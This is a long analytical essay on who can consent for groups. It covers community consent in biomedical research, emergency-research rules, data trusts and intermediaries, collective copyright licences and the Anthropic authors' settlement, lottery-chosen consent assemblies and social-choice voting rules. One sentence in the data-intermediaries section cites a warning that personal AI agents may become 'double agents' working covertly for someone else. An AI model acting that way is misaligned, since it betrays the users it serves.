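In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, the bioethicists Weijer and Emanuel (2000) proposed a way to decide when a community's consent is needed. Researchers first look at the community's characteristics, such as whether it has a common culture, shared institutions and a government, and then determine which protections those characteristics make possible. Community consent requires a "legitimate political authority", such as a legislature, mayor or tribal council, that can make binding decisions for the members. The requirements for consultation are lower because the people consulted only give advice.

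The table applies the scheme to three groups. In every case, the people who take part must also consent for themselves.

| Group under study | Who could decide for it | Added protection |
|---|---|---|
| The Havasupai | The tribal council | Community consent and consultation |
| Ashkenazi Jews, in research on breast-cancer genes | No single authority, though there are organisations to talk to | Consultation |
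| People with the same blood type | Nobody, and they have no shared institutions | None |

*What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (Gallo, Weijer and colleagues, 2012) gives the Ashkenazi example and applies the scheme to trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment. Even if the participants were anonymous, readers could still conclude that Ashkenazi Jews in general are prone to breast cancer. The group therefore has an interest to protect, even though no one can consent on its behalf.

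Gallo and colleagues add two tests for a gatekeeper, the person who agrees on a group's behalf. First, the gatekeeper's authority must extend to the decision at hand. A mayor with authority over roads, for example, may have no authority over the use of residents' DNA. Second, the people affected must be broadly satisfied with having the gatekeeper make such decisions. If it is unclear whether a gatekeeper meets these tests, researchers should consult the members directly, partly because leaders' views are often a poor guide to what members think.

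Gallo and colleagues also deny that a gatekeeper can consent in place of competent members. Someone who makes medical decisions for an unconscious relative usually knows the patient and acts because the patient can't. A gatekeeper typically knows few of the members personally, and the members can speak for themselves. In one Canadian trial of a school exercise programme, teachers agreed to the programme on their pupils' behalf, whether or not the parents had agreed to let researchers evaluate the children. Gallo and colleagues hold that a community's refusal keeps researchers out, but its agreement only lets them ask individuals for consent.

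The philosopher Robert Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, thinks that researchers seldom need separate consent from a community, because people in a democracy control research through the legislators they elect, so a researcher who follows the law already has the community's permission. Steel also asks where a requirement for separate consent would stop. For example, a French trial tested an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. If gay men as a group should decide on the trial because it affects them all, everyone else who might catch a resistant infection seems to have a similar claim.

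Steel's argument is a good objection to creating a new committee for every affected group. It is a weaker objection to consent by Indigenous peoples with their own governments, because obeying local law on a reservation can mean obeying the tribe. It is stronger in the case of Māori, who vote in New Zealand's parliamentary elections. But the UN declaration calls for consent through a people's own institutions because a national majority can outvote that people. Steel accepts that a state may treat a minority so badly that the state cannot speak for it, though he would keep such exceptions narrow.

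For those exceptions, Steel compares the community to an incapacitated patient with no surrogate. Sometimes doctors should wait until such a patient recovers, and sometimes they should treat him in his best interests. Steel would let researchers in a poor region test reflective roof coatings that cool houses without first setting up a body to give consent, because delay causes deaths and hardly anyone objects to a cooler house. He would be much more cautious where researchers can't tell whether the community would accept the project. The Havasupai migration study would clearly have needed that caution.

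### Juengst's objection about genetic groups

Eric Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, argued that group permission could not work in population genetics. Geneticists study what he calls *demes*, populations whose members mostly have children with one another. Nobody knows who belongs to a deme until the research is under way, so researchers cannot ask for its permission beforehand. Juengst also held that a deme has no moral standing, because it is a pattern of ancestry with no shared life or projects that a researcher could disrespect.

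A researcher can ask a tribe or a religious community instead, but Juengst thought this could make things worse, because it ties the results to the community's name and exposes its members to stigma that their leaders' earlier approval can't prevent. He preferred that researchers avoid recruiting by social group. If they couldn't, he thought they should warn participants about the risk to groups they care about, and each participant should weigh that risk when deciding whether to take part.

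One reply is that many researchers do choose their subjects by social group. The Arizona State researchers went to Supai Village because the Havasupai lived there, not to find an unknown deme, and the tribe's council was easy to find. Whether or not a deme has moral standing, the tribe named in the results can be harmed and can be asked for consent.

Another reply is that a group can be asked for permission more than once. *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia* describes Taiwanese law, which requires the consent of Indigenous groups for research on their members and again for publishing the results. A council that sees a finding before publication can object to how researchers word it, or to having its people named. A second consent answers much of Juengst's worry about risks that appear after approval, but it could harm science, because a group could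 suppress a true result that it dislikes. Giving the group only a right to comment and to have its name removed would avoid most of that harm.

Neither reply helps if the researchers can get the same result without the group. If the Havasupai had refused, geneticists could still have studied neighbouring peoples and drawn conclusions about the whole region. Indigenous people also disagree about who should consent. Participants in workshops on Australian guidelines for genomic research could not agree on whether to expect collective or individual consent, and *Ask the people* reports that the organisers chose not to force a resolution.

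Juengst's objection applies most fully to groups that software finds. An insurer's model may sort customers by their shopping hours and typing speed into a cluster that no one has named. The people in it don't know they have been grouped, and they have no elders or council to ask. No gatekeeper can consent for them, though regulators can protect them with general rules.

### Emergency research on unconscious patients

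US law requires researchers to consult a community in one case where nobody in it could consent. A patient whose heart has stopped, or who is bleeding to death after a car crash, can't agree to join a trial, and her family may not arrive in time. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, adopted a rule that allows some of these trials to proceed without consent (section 50.24 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations).

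The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer her a prospect of direct benefit. It must also be impracticable to run the trial with consent, or to work out beforehand who will need the treatment. The researchers must commit to trying to reach a legal representative in the time available. If they can't reach one, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects.

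Before the trial starts, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publish its plans and risks. They must publish the results afterwards. As Steel explains, the FDA expects researchers to consider what the community tells them but does not require them to follow it; the review board makes the decision.

The FDA was right not to ask for the community's consent. A city council has no authority over a resident's body, even if it runs the ambulances, and the residents were competent adults until they collapsed. A community can, however, provide evidence of what a patient would want. If most people at a series of meetings say they would want the experimental treatment, an unconscious stranger from the same city probably would too. This is a cruder version of the prediction that relatives make at the bedside,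 and it has the same problems. People who come to a meeting about cardiac arrest are not a typical sample, which is one reason to prefer a randomly selected panel.

Consultation can also help people act for themselves. Some trials have offered bracelets to residents who don't want to be enrolled, so that paramedics will know to leave them out. Few people hear about a trial and send for a bracelet, so researchers can't infer much about a patient's wishes from the lack of one. But when a patient wears one, researchers know that the patient refused in advance.

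The FDA's rule on emergency research is a poor precedent for an AI company that wants to train on a community's recordings after a few public meetings. The rule lets researchers proceed without consent because the patient may die while they wait and the treatment may save her. A speaker whose voice is in an archive gets no such benefit from the training, and the company can usually wait for an answer.

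## Can a data trust or a licensing body agree for people it has never met?

A company willing to wait for permission may need it from millions of people, most of whom will never read the request. A data trust is meant to decide for them. Its members put their data rights under the control of trustees, who owe them a legal duty and decide who may use the data and on what terms. These members chose to join, but some older copyright licensing bodies also license the work of authors who never joined.

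### What people put into a data trust

Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), proposed that people pool their rights over data, not necessarily the data themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them, move some of it elsewhere and, in some circumstances, have it erased. One user's request hardly matters to a social network, but a trustee who could move or erase the data of a hundred thousand users might be able to negotiate with it.

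A 2019 report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argued that nobody can hold data in trust because data are not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds a right. Someone who looks after a bank account for a child, for example, holds a right to payment from the bank rather than the cash itself. English courts have even accepted a trust over contracts that the parties could not transfer.

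Trustees owe members undivided loyalty, which is a stricter duty than the ordinary one to take reasonable care. They may take a fee for their work but may not otherwise profit from the trust, and if a member sues, they have to show that they acted in the members' interests. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to make technology companies the guardians of their own users' data, because a company's duty to profit from the data for its shareholders would conflict with its loyalty to users.

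People would choose among many trusts. One might open its members' records to medical researchers, another might seek the highest price for them, and another might refuse nearly all requests. Members could switch when their views changed. A trust's terms could require trustees to consult members, and English courts can replace trustees who betray their members, but for most members the practical remedy would be to leave.

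A smart speaker records a whole household, so when one person leaves a data trust, it may be impossible to separate her data from her flatmates'. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust set its own rules for this.

A trust can also affect people who never joined. A woman who contributes her genome reveals a good deal about her brother's. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a family trust, in which she contributes her genome for the benefit of her children or other relatives. If her brother were a beneficiary, the trustees would owe him a duty, but that duty would not give them standing to consent for him.

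They also raise the possibility of assigning people who don't choose a trust to a publicly funded one, as some countries enrol workers in a default pension. They urge great caution, with frequent reminders and an easy way to leave. The comparison with pensions is limited, because a worker can usually move her savings later, while nobody can take back medical records that a default trust has licensed for AI training. A default trust would be much easier to defend if its powers were limited to requesting information, objecting and refusing.

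### Exercising rights and giving consent

The GDPR lets a person have a non-profit body complain to a regulator or go to court for her, but does not say whether she can delegate her rights to access, move or erase her data. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that she could not without new legislation. *Intermediating data rights exercises* argues that she can, because she keeps a right when she authorises someone else to use it. This view seems better, since a patient who sends a solicitor to collect her medical file still has the right to see it.

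The ICO, the British data regulator, says in *Asking someone to act on your behalf* that the UK version of the GDPR gives people no specific right to appoint a representative. In most circumstances, though, it expects organisations to deal with a representative who has proper authority. The UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) says companies cite the legal uncertainty when they reject requests from representatives. The government is consulting on several remedies, including an amendment that would expressly let people delegate their data rights.

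Consent is a harder case than access or erasure. Under the GDPR, it must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, says in a summary of its guidelines that scrolling through a page is not enough to give consent, and that a company must be able to show that it obtained valid consent (EDPB (2026)).

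The law lets others consent for people who can't. Parents consent for young children online, and Mondaq's *German Court Issues GDPR Ruling On Data Subject's Consent* describes a decision in Gießen that a custodian can do the same for an adult. But if a competent adult joins a trust by signing a form that lets the trustees agree to whatever they think best, her consent is probably neither specific nor informed, because she knows who will decide but not what they will decide.

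A trust with narrower terms might work. Suppose the terms say that public hospitals may use members' scans to train software that detects lung cancer. A member's signature on joining could then be her own consent, and the trustees would only check that each project fits the terms. Delacroix and Lawrence note that the GDPR also lets researchers define their purpose as a broad area of research. A company building a general-purpose chatbot can't easily rely on that provision. It would probably have to negotiate terms with the trustees and then ask each member. Members would get a better offer but would still have to read it.

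### Europe's regulated intermediaries

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 also leaves the final decision with the individual. It regulates data intermediaries, which are services that connect people who have data with organisations that want to use the data. An intermediary must notify a public authority before it starts, run the service through a separate company, and use the data only to pass them on. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest and explain the proposed uses "before data subjects give consent". If it collects consents, it must also give people tools to withdraw them.

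The act also covers data cooperatives, which belong to the people whose data they handle. One of the UK government's examples is Rodeo, an app that pools delivery couriers' earnings data and suggests where and when to find work. Members of a cooperative typically elect its board, whereas members of a trust rely mainly on the trustees' duty and the courts. A cooperative can negotiate for its members, but the act's preamble says that data rights are personal and that nobody can waive them. A majority of couriers therefore can't consent for the rest, although a majority of workers in a unionised American warehouse perhaps can.

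In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed repealing the Data Governance Act and moving a lighter version of its rules into another law. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), explains that the existing rules are too strict for intermediaries to be financially sustainable. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary could sell other services through the same company as long as it kept them separate from its intermediary work.

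The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected to this "lighter trust architecture". The objection has force because staff who advise people on sharing data would work for a company that may profit from more sharing. But strict duties protect nobody if no intermediary can afford to operate under them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, and they must still negotiate with Parliament. Two parliamentary committees had put new rules on intermediaries into their own draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

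Another part of the package may matter more to data trusts because it could let companies train AI on personal data without consent, leaving trusts with no consent to withhold. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that member states were likely to approve what campaigners call a blanket permission for AI training. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) lists easier AI training among the aims of the position they agreed on.

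The trust's other rights would shrink too. As Delacroix and Lawrence explain, the right to move data applies only where a company relies on consent or a contract, and a company with an overriding legitimate interest can refuse to erase data. But the Commission's original proposal kept an unconditional right to object to AI training. A trust that could object for all its members at once would still be useful, but as a way to refuse rather than to consent.

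### California's agents and India's consent managers

In California, a consumer can authorise any person or company to send data requests for her, and the agent needs no licence. The UK government's paper explains that a business may ask the agent for proof of permission and check with the consumer. Agents mostly ask businesses to disclose, delete or stop selling her data. These requests are less risky for her than consent would be, but an ex-husband posing as her agent could still do damage, so the checks are worth having. If an adult consumer does nothing, a business may generally go on selling her data.

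India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 created consent managers, companies that give a person one place to grant, review and withdraw her consent to many organisations. Rules published in November 2025 require a consent manager to register with the data protection board, avoid conflicts of interest, act as a fiduciary for its users and handle shared data in a form that it can't read. Registration was due to start a year after publication. The manager passes on decisions that the user makes herself, so nobody gets permission if she doesn't respond. Consent managers make consent much easier to record and withdraw, but the user still has to understand every request.

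The UK government suggests that AI agents could eventually manage permissions within limits their users set. This would spare people the reading but bring back the trustee's conflict of interest in a new form. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, warns that personal AI agents without duties of care and loyalty may become "double agents", working covertly for someone else.

### Why so few people have joined

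Data trusts have been easier to propose than to run. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute, 2021) reports a survey of 45 people who ran or worked on data trusts and similar projects. Their projects did many of the things a trust is supposed to do, but doing all of them was still difficult.

Five years later, the UK government's examples of data trusts were still mostly plans. Brixham Data Trust, named after a town in Devon, "intends to manage" residents' rights over local data, and the University of Southampton is still developing a trust for data on pregnancy loss. The third example, Worker Info Exchange, already requests data from companies for gig workers who want to challenge automated decisions. The government gives no membership figures for any of them, and reliable figures are scarce. In the EU, only 27 data intermediaries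 registered, against the 100 to 150 expected, according to *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide by the software vendor SealMetrics.

The UK government blames legal uncertainty, uncooperative companies and low public awareness, each of which makes the others worse. Companies that are unsure of the law delay responding to requests, users who get nothing give up, and a service with few users can't afford to challenge the companies.

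Money is probably as large a problem. The UK government cites an estimate by the competition regulator that an easier way to export Google search data could be worth around £1 million a year to users if 50,000 to 100,000 more people used it. Few people will study a trust's terms for £10 to £20 each, and a trust that took a tenth of the total would have £100,000 a year to pay trustees, lawyers and security engineers. Trustees who are barred from profiting from the data also have less to offer investors than a data broker does.

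The best-known failure had a different cause. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to control data from sensors in a new waterfront district of Toronto. It designed the trust around its own project, and people walking past the sensors would not have joined anything. The company's privacy adviser, Ann Cavoukian, resigned after learning that other companies in the district would not have to remove people's identities from the data. The trust was dropped in 2019, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project the next year, citing economic uncertainty.

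People do make decisions about their data when the choice is simple. In 2021 the British government planned to collect the family doctors' records of 55 million patients in England. More than a million people opted out within weeks, and the government postponed the plan. Opting out required only one form, whereas joining a trust means finding one, comparing its terms with those of others and believing that it will last.

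### Copyright licences for authors who never joined

In copyright, proxies have acted for large groups of authors for much longer. The table compares four ways someone has licensed books or other works, or settled claims over them, for many authors at once.

| Arrangement | Who chose the proxy | Who gets the money | What an author's silence counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended collective licence | The society's members, with a statute extending its reach to everyone else | Members and non-members, after the society's costs | Permission, until the author opts out |
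| Academic publishers' AI deals | The author, by signing a publishing contract | The publisher, which may owe the author a royalty | Nothing, because nobody asks |
| HarperCollins's 2024 AI offer | The author, by signing a publishing contract | Publisher and author equally | Refusal |
| Anthropic settlement | Three authors who sued, with a judge's approval | Authors, publishers and the lawyers | Giving up claims over past copying |

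A café that plays the radio can't ask every songwriter for permission, so it pays a collecting society, which licenses its members' songs and shares out the fees. In the 1960s the Nordic countries began letting a society that represented enough authors in a field negotiate licences that also covered authors who had never joined. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets any member state do the same where asking authors individually is impractical. The society must treat non-members equally, the scheme must be publicised, and authors must be able to opt out at any time.

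The European Court of Justice had set a stricter test in 2016. A French law let a society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book being listed in a public database. The court accepted that consent can be implicit, but held that each author must actually be informed first, so silence from an author who had never heard of the database did not count as consent. The 2019 directive removed this obstacle by giving such schemes a basis in legislation. An extended licence is therefore better understood as a legal limit on the author's right, with payment, than as the author's consent.

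Spain's culture ministry proposed extended licences for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew the plan weeks later, after many artists objected. Their objection is understandable, because a song on the radio earns its writer a fee and may win her listeners, while a music generator trained on the song may compete with her. The fact that a collecting society's members accept radio licences is therefore poor evidence that non-members would accept licences for AI training. The society also has its own reason to agree to them, since a larger catalogue brings in more fees.

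Publishers' authority comes from contracts. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal worth over $10 million to give Microsoft access to its content for AI. Many of the scholars who wrote that content learned of the deal from the news. Academics often assign their copyright to the publisher, so the publisher probably needed no further permission. An heir who licenses a dead person's letters is in a similar position, but the publisher could have contacted these authors.

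Publishers can ask authors first, as HarperCollins did later that year when it invited some of its authors to include older non-fiction books in a three-year AI training licence. Each book would earn the author $2,500 and HarperCollins the same. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith publicly refused. The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, argues that ordinary trade-book contracts don't give publishers the right to license AI training. Even where a contract does allow it, an author who signed in 2005 to publish a monograph can hardly have had chatbots in mind.

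### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, held that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library from more than seven million pirated copies was not. He then allowed the three to represent other copyright owners in a class action. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 before lawyers' fees for each of about 480,000 books.

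The class members didn't choose these three writers. American law tries to make up for this by requiring that a judge find the representatives will adequately protect the class, and that members be notified and allowed to opt out. Alsup at first declined to approve the deal, worried that the lawyers would force it on authors. He gave preliminary approval later in September, after the lawyers supplied more detail about the books covered and the claims process.

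The class also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits, which excluded many foreign and self-published writers. They got no money, but they kept any claims they had. Within the class, authors and publishers had competing interests because both might own rights in the same book. The default for most trade books was an equal split between them.

A class member who did nothing gave up her claims over the pirated copies and risked receiving no payment, since the money went to books for which somebody filed a claim. This is harsh on an author who missed the notice, although few authors would have sued Anthropic alone. In 2011 another American judge rejected a settlement that would have taken much more from silent authors, by letting Google sell digital copies of out-of-print books in future unless their owners objected. He suggested that an opt-in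 scheme would answer many of his concerns. The Anthropic settlement covers only past conduct, so an author who ignored it has not licensed any future training.

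## How can a whole population's yes be worked out?

Extended licences and class settlements bind authors who never replied, mainly because asking each of them would cost too much. Another way to decide for millions of people is to ask a few dozen of them, give them time to understand the question, and let their answer stand for everyone's. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, call such a panel a consent assembly. They argue that nobody can read every notice, that companies often can't trace the people in old data, and that one person's choice about her data can expose someone else.

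An assembly would also take less of people's time than sending every adult a notice. In a country of ten million adults, a notice that took each of them one minute to read would take about 21,000 eight-hour days in total. A large assembly of 100 people meeting for 20 days would take 2,000, and its members would know far more about the question by the end.

### A panel chosen by lottery

Kyi and colleagues adapt the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used to debate same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. A second lottery among those who volunteer fills between 30 and 200 seats, balancing the panel by age, gender, income and similar traits. Politicians and anyone with a personal or professional interest in the subject can't take part. For questions of consent, Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy and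 hold separate assemblies for groups that face particular risks.

A regulator or a company starts the process with a written request that explains what it wants to do with the data, why, and what the likely effects are. A neutral body, such as the national data-protection authority, runs the assembly. Members hear from and question companies, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, then discuss the request with a facilitator. They decide about a purpose, such as measuring whether advertisements work, rather than about one company, because holding an assembly for every company would be unmanageable. They may still set different terms for different kinds of organisation, for example hospitals and shops.

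The assembly can agree, agree with conditions, or refuse. After a refusal, the applicant has to change its proposal and bring it to another assembly. Regulators and companies that depart from a recommendation should publicly explain why. When technology or the law changes, a new set of members considers the question again.

An assembly would recommend agreeing to a request, or refusing it, only if at least 75% of its members supported that recommendation. An assembly that split 60 to 40 against a request would recommend nothing. Treating anything short of 75% in favour as a refusal would be safer, since a company that has to wait for data usually loses little.

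Panels are small, so luck affects the result. Suppose 70% of the population would agree to a request after the same briefing. If members decided independently, a panel of 100 would still reach 75% about one time in six, and a panel of 15 about three times in ten. A company that put the same question to four panels of 100 in turn would have about an even chance of at least one yes. Kyi and colleagues require the proposal to change after a refusal, but this helps only if the regulator rejects cosmetic changes.

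The required level of agreement may also be easier to reach than it seems. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which three-quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90% agreement. People who have spent weeks together probably draft proposals that most of them can support. This is one attraction of the method, but it also means the panel's answer can differ from what the same people would have said if they hadn't met.

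The people an assembly represents have no control over who sits on it, because its members are picked by lottery. Workers, by contrast, can sometimes vote on whether to ratify a contract their union has accepted. The assembly's authority would have to come from a law. Without one, its answer is only evidence of what people would say if they were well informed. It has an advantage over a relative's guess about what a patient would want, because the members are also deciding about their own data and will live with the result.

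### Two imagined requests

Nobody has yet held a consent assembly. Kyi and colleagues used speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine a future arrangement in detail and work out what would have to change to bring it about. They wrote two scenarios and had an outside expert on citizens' assemblies check that they were realistic. The researchers made up the votes in both, so the outcomes are not evidence of what real members would decide.

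In one scenario, many websites want to record how visitors click and scroll to improve their design. After complaints about cookie banners, the data-protection authority asks an assembly to choose a default for the whole country. The authority selects both people who log in to websites and people who only browse, and holds another assembly for people who use accessibility features. Some members at first think "improvement" means advertising, and experts correct them. The assembly agrees to data collection that makes sites work better, but refuses to let companies use the data to experiment on users, deliver advertisements or design addictive interfaces.

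In the other, a start-up wants to train an image generator and offers to pay several online platforms for their users' pictures. The users had once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". Some have since deleted their accounts, and many of the pictures show friends or strangers who never had accounts. The platforms fear a scandal and ask for an assembly. The authority invites both people who have uploaded pictures and people who haven't. It also runs an assembly of women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed them. The main assembly refuses, arguing that the uploaders could not have foreseen this use when they agreed to the platforms' terms.

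The separate assemblies raise a problem that the scenarios avoid. Kyi and colleagues would apply a subgroup's decision to that subgroup, which works for website settings because a site can treat visitors with screen readers differently. But if the main assembly had said yes and the women had said no, the start-up would have had to remove every picture of a woman, leaving its generator bad at depicting women. Where a developer can't separate the data, either the general yes or the subgroup's no has to prevail.

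The nearest thing to a real trial is probably a citizen panel at the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, a research resource that controls access to data for studies. According to Understanding Patient Data, the panel ran from 2024 to 2026 and could review the collaboration's procedures and challenge its decisions. Understanding Patient Data's *Q&A With Lidis Garbovan*, an interview with the panel's lead researcher, describes it as a pilot that provided recommendations. The panel had no power to consent.

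### Why European law gets in the way

The GDPR requires consent to be specific. The EDPB takes this to mean that a company with several purposes should ask about each one separately, and it gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague. The purpose in Kyi and colleagues' website scenario is nearly the same, though their imagined assembly makes it much more precise by listing what companies may not do with the data.

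More precise wording would not be enough, though, because the GDPR also requires the consent to be the person's own, and an assembly's vote is not an act of each person whose clicks a website records. Kyi and colleagues concede that a collective decision may not match each person's preference and may be hard to make as specific as the GDPR requires.

They suggest several ways round this. Assemblies could recommend default settings that each person then accepts or changes, so legal consent would stay with the individual. Assembly decisions could also become part of industry codes of conduct, which the GDPR already provides for, or lawmakers could add them to the regulation's list of lawful grounds for using data. Default settings are the most promising option, because they preserve individual consent without leaving each person to negotiate with the company alone. Adding a lawful ground may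 be good policy, but it would be a permission granted by statute after public consultation. Calling it individual consent would be misleading, as it is with extended copyright licences.

Kyi and colleagues would also let individuals opt out of an assembly's decision. This protects people who know about the decision and can identify their data, but not strangers in the background of other people's holiday photographs, who are a large part of the reason for holding an assembly.

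### Adding up what people will accept

Discussion sometimes leaves a panel divided, and the members' answers must then be combined into one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to do this. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) apply it to consent and present their work as a complement to consent assemblies. In their model, each person ranks a list of options and marks which are acceptable, and everything she accepts must rank above everything she rejects. A rule then uses these ballots to determine which options have society's consent, which may be all, some or none of them.

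Dong and colleagues give three reasons for refusing an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

The obvious way to measure support is a threshold rule, which passes every option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Kyi and colleagues' 75% requirement is an example. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule must be of this type if it judges each option independently of the others, treats all voters alike, treats two options alike if each person rates them the same, and never drops an option because one more person accepts it.

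A threshold rule counts rejections without measuring how strongly people object. It gives the same result whether thirty people in a hundred mildly dislike a proposal for unrelated reasons or thirty members of one religious community consider it the worst option on the list.

### When three people can stop seven

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's 1981 idea that a group should be able to veto a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. They call their version the disapproval veto core. In a population of n people, a group S with |S| members can block an option if every member rejects it and the options they all rank above it make up more than 1 − |S|/n of all options.

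Suppose a hospital asks ten patients about five uses of their records: cancer research, staff planning, a diagnostic tool, teaching medical students, and training a commercial chatbot. Seven patients accept the chatbot, and the other three reject it and rank it last. Those three prefer all four other uses to it, which is 4/5, or 0.8, of the list. To block the chatbot, three patients out of ten must prefer more than 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, of the list to it, so they can block it even though the other seven accept it. If only two patients objected, they would need more than 0.8, so they couldn't block it.

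The table shows how the result depends on how many patients object and how much the objectors agree with each other. In each case, all the other patients accept the chatbot.

| Patients who reject the chatbot | Where they rank it | Share of uses that all of them rank higher | Share they must exceed | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Last | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | Last | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
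| 3 | Fourth, with the same use last | 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| 3 | Fourth, each with a different use last | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |
| 5 | Fourth, with the same use last | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |

A group can't veto everything it mildly dislikes, because its veto covers only options at the bottom of its members' rankings. Moulin showed that a proportional veto is the strongest that every group can have without sometimes ruling out every option. The rule is also easy to explain to the losing side, because someone can identify who blocked each rejected option and which rankings entitled them to do so.

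But the veto depends on what else is on the list. If the hospital asks only about the chatbot, the patients have nothing to rank above it, so the share is 0 and nobody can block it, even if all ten reject it. The hospital could also add a decoy, such as publishing the records with patients' names attached. If the three objectors rank the decoy last, they rank only four uses out of six above the chatbot. That is about 0.67, less than the 0.7 they need, so they lose their veto even though their opinion of the chatbot hasn't changed.

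Dong and colleagues assume honest voting and leave strategic voting to later work. When the company that wants the data writes the options people vote on, a dishonest list seems at least as serious a risk as strategic voting. A neutral body or the assembly's own members should write the options instead.

### Weighing the objectors against the supporters

The disapproval veto core is a poor measure of consent because it has no minimum level of support. If all ten patients reject all five uses but agree that the chatbot is the least bad, the chatbot passes without anyone's approval, because no patient ranks any other use above it.

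To fix this, Dong and colleagues propose the approval-weighted veto core. The objectors must still all reject the option, but the rule divides their number by the number of people who accept it, instead of by the whole population. They can block the option if the result is greater than 1 minus the share of options that they all rank above it. In the hospital example, if two objectors rank the chatbot last and eight people accept it, the result is 0.25, which is greater than 0.2, so the objectors can block it. If one person objects and nine accept, the result is about 0.11, so the objector can't block it.

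Under this version, an option fails if more people reject it than accept it, because the ratio of objectors to supporters is then above 1 and the threshold for blocking an option is never higher than 1. An option that nobody accepts fails automatically. If the hospital asks only about the chatbot, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. A small group gets little more than its proportional veto, while a group close to half the population gets nearly twice its proportional veto. Decoys are also less effective, though two would still defeat the three objectors.

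The weighted version also removes an oddity of the original. Suppose five new patients join the ten, reject all five uses, and rank the chatbot as the least bad. Eight of the fifteen patients now reject it. But under the original version, the three who rank it last are only a fifth of the population, so they must exceed 0.8 to block it, and they can't. The chatbot passes because more people who reject it have joined. Under the weighted version, the three still face seven supporters and can still block it.

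The approval-weighted rule is quite demanding. If eight out of ten patients support the chatbot, it passes Kyi and colleagues' 75% threshold, but the other two can stop it under the weighted rule if they object strongly enough. The weighted rule seems right for intimate data, where those two patients may have the most to lose. For staff planning, it would give too much power to people with eccentric rankings.

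### When a better option rules out a good one

Dong and colleagues' remaining reason for refusal is that a clearly better option exists. At a minimum, if everyone accepts some option, any option that somebody rejects should fail. Their rule compares options in pairs. Option A gets a point against option B from each person who accepts A but rejects B, and from each person who rejects both but prefers A. An option survives if it is linked to every other option by a chain of comparisons in which each option beats or ties the next. They apply this rule to the options that pass the approval-weighted rule, and the combination respects all three reasons.

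This makes sense when only one of the options can be chosen, such as three sets of terms for the same research project. If all the patients accept the terms that delete their records after a year, there is little excuse for the terms that keep them forever. It makes less sense for the hospital's list, because a hospital can use records for both cancer research and staff planning. Universal support for cancer research is no reason to forbid staff planning because one patient objects to it.

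### Tests on five sets of data

Dong and colleagues ran their rules on ballots from five sources. In CoVal, a data set from OpenAI, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag answers as unacceptable. The political ballots came from surveys about real elections. For the kidney ballots, they used 301 people's survey answers about who should get a transplant to score 100 imaginary recipients. For the Moral Machine ballots, they used answers from an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare to score 100 imaginary policies. They generated the remaining ballots by computer. The table counts the ballots on which each rule let through at least one option that it arguably shouldn't have.

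| Source | Ballots | Majority threshold passed an option that a minority could block under the veto core | Veto core passed an option that fewer than half accept | Approval-weighted rule did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 | 0 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 115 | 347 | 0 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 | 0 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column were guaranteed, because Dong and colleagues had already proved that the approval-weighted rule can't make either mistake. The results are useful because they show how often the simpler rules go wrong on realistic ballots. The veto core passed options that hardly anyone accepted. On the political ballots, the least popular option it passed typically had 4% support. A simple majority threshold did better, but on more than half of the kidney ballots it overrode a minority that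 had a proportional claim to a veto.

The approval-weighted rule passed about as many options as the majority threshold did, so protecting minorities barely reduced the number of options overall. On 175 CoVal ballots, at least one option was acceptable to everyone, yet on 132 of these the rule still passed options that somebody rejected. The combined rule never did this, but on the kidney ballots it usually left only one or two recipients out of a hundred.

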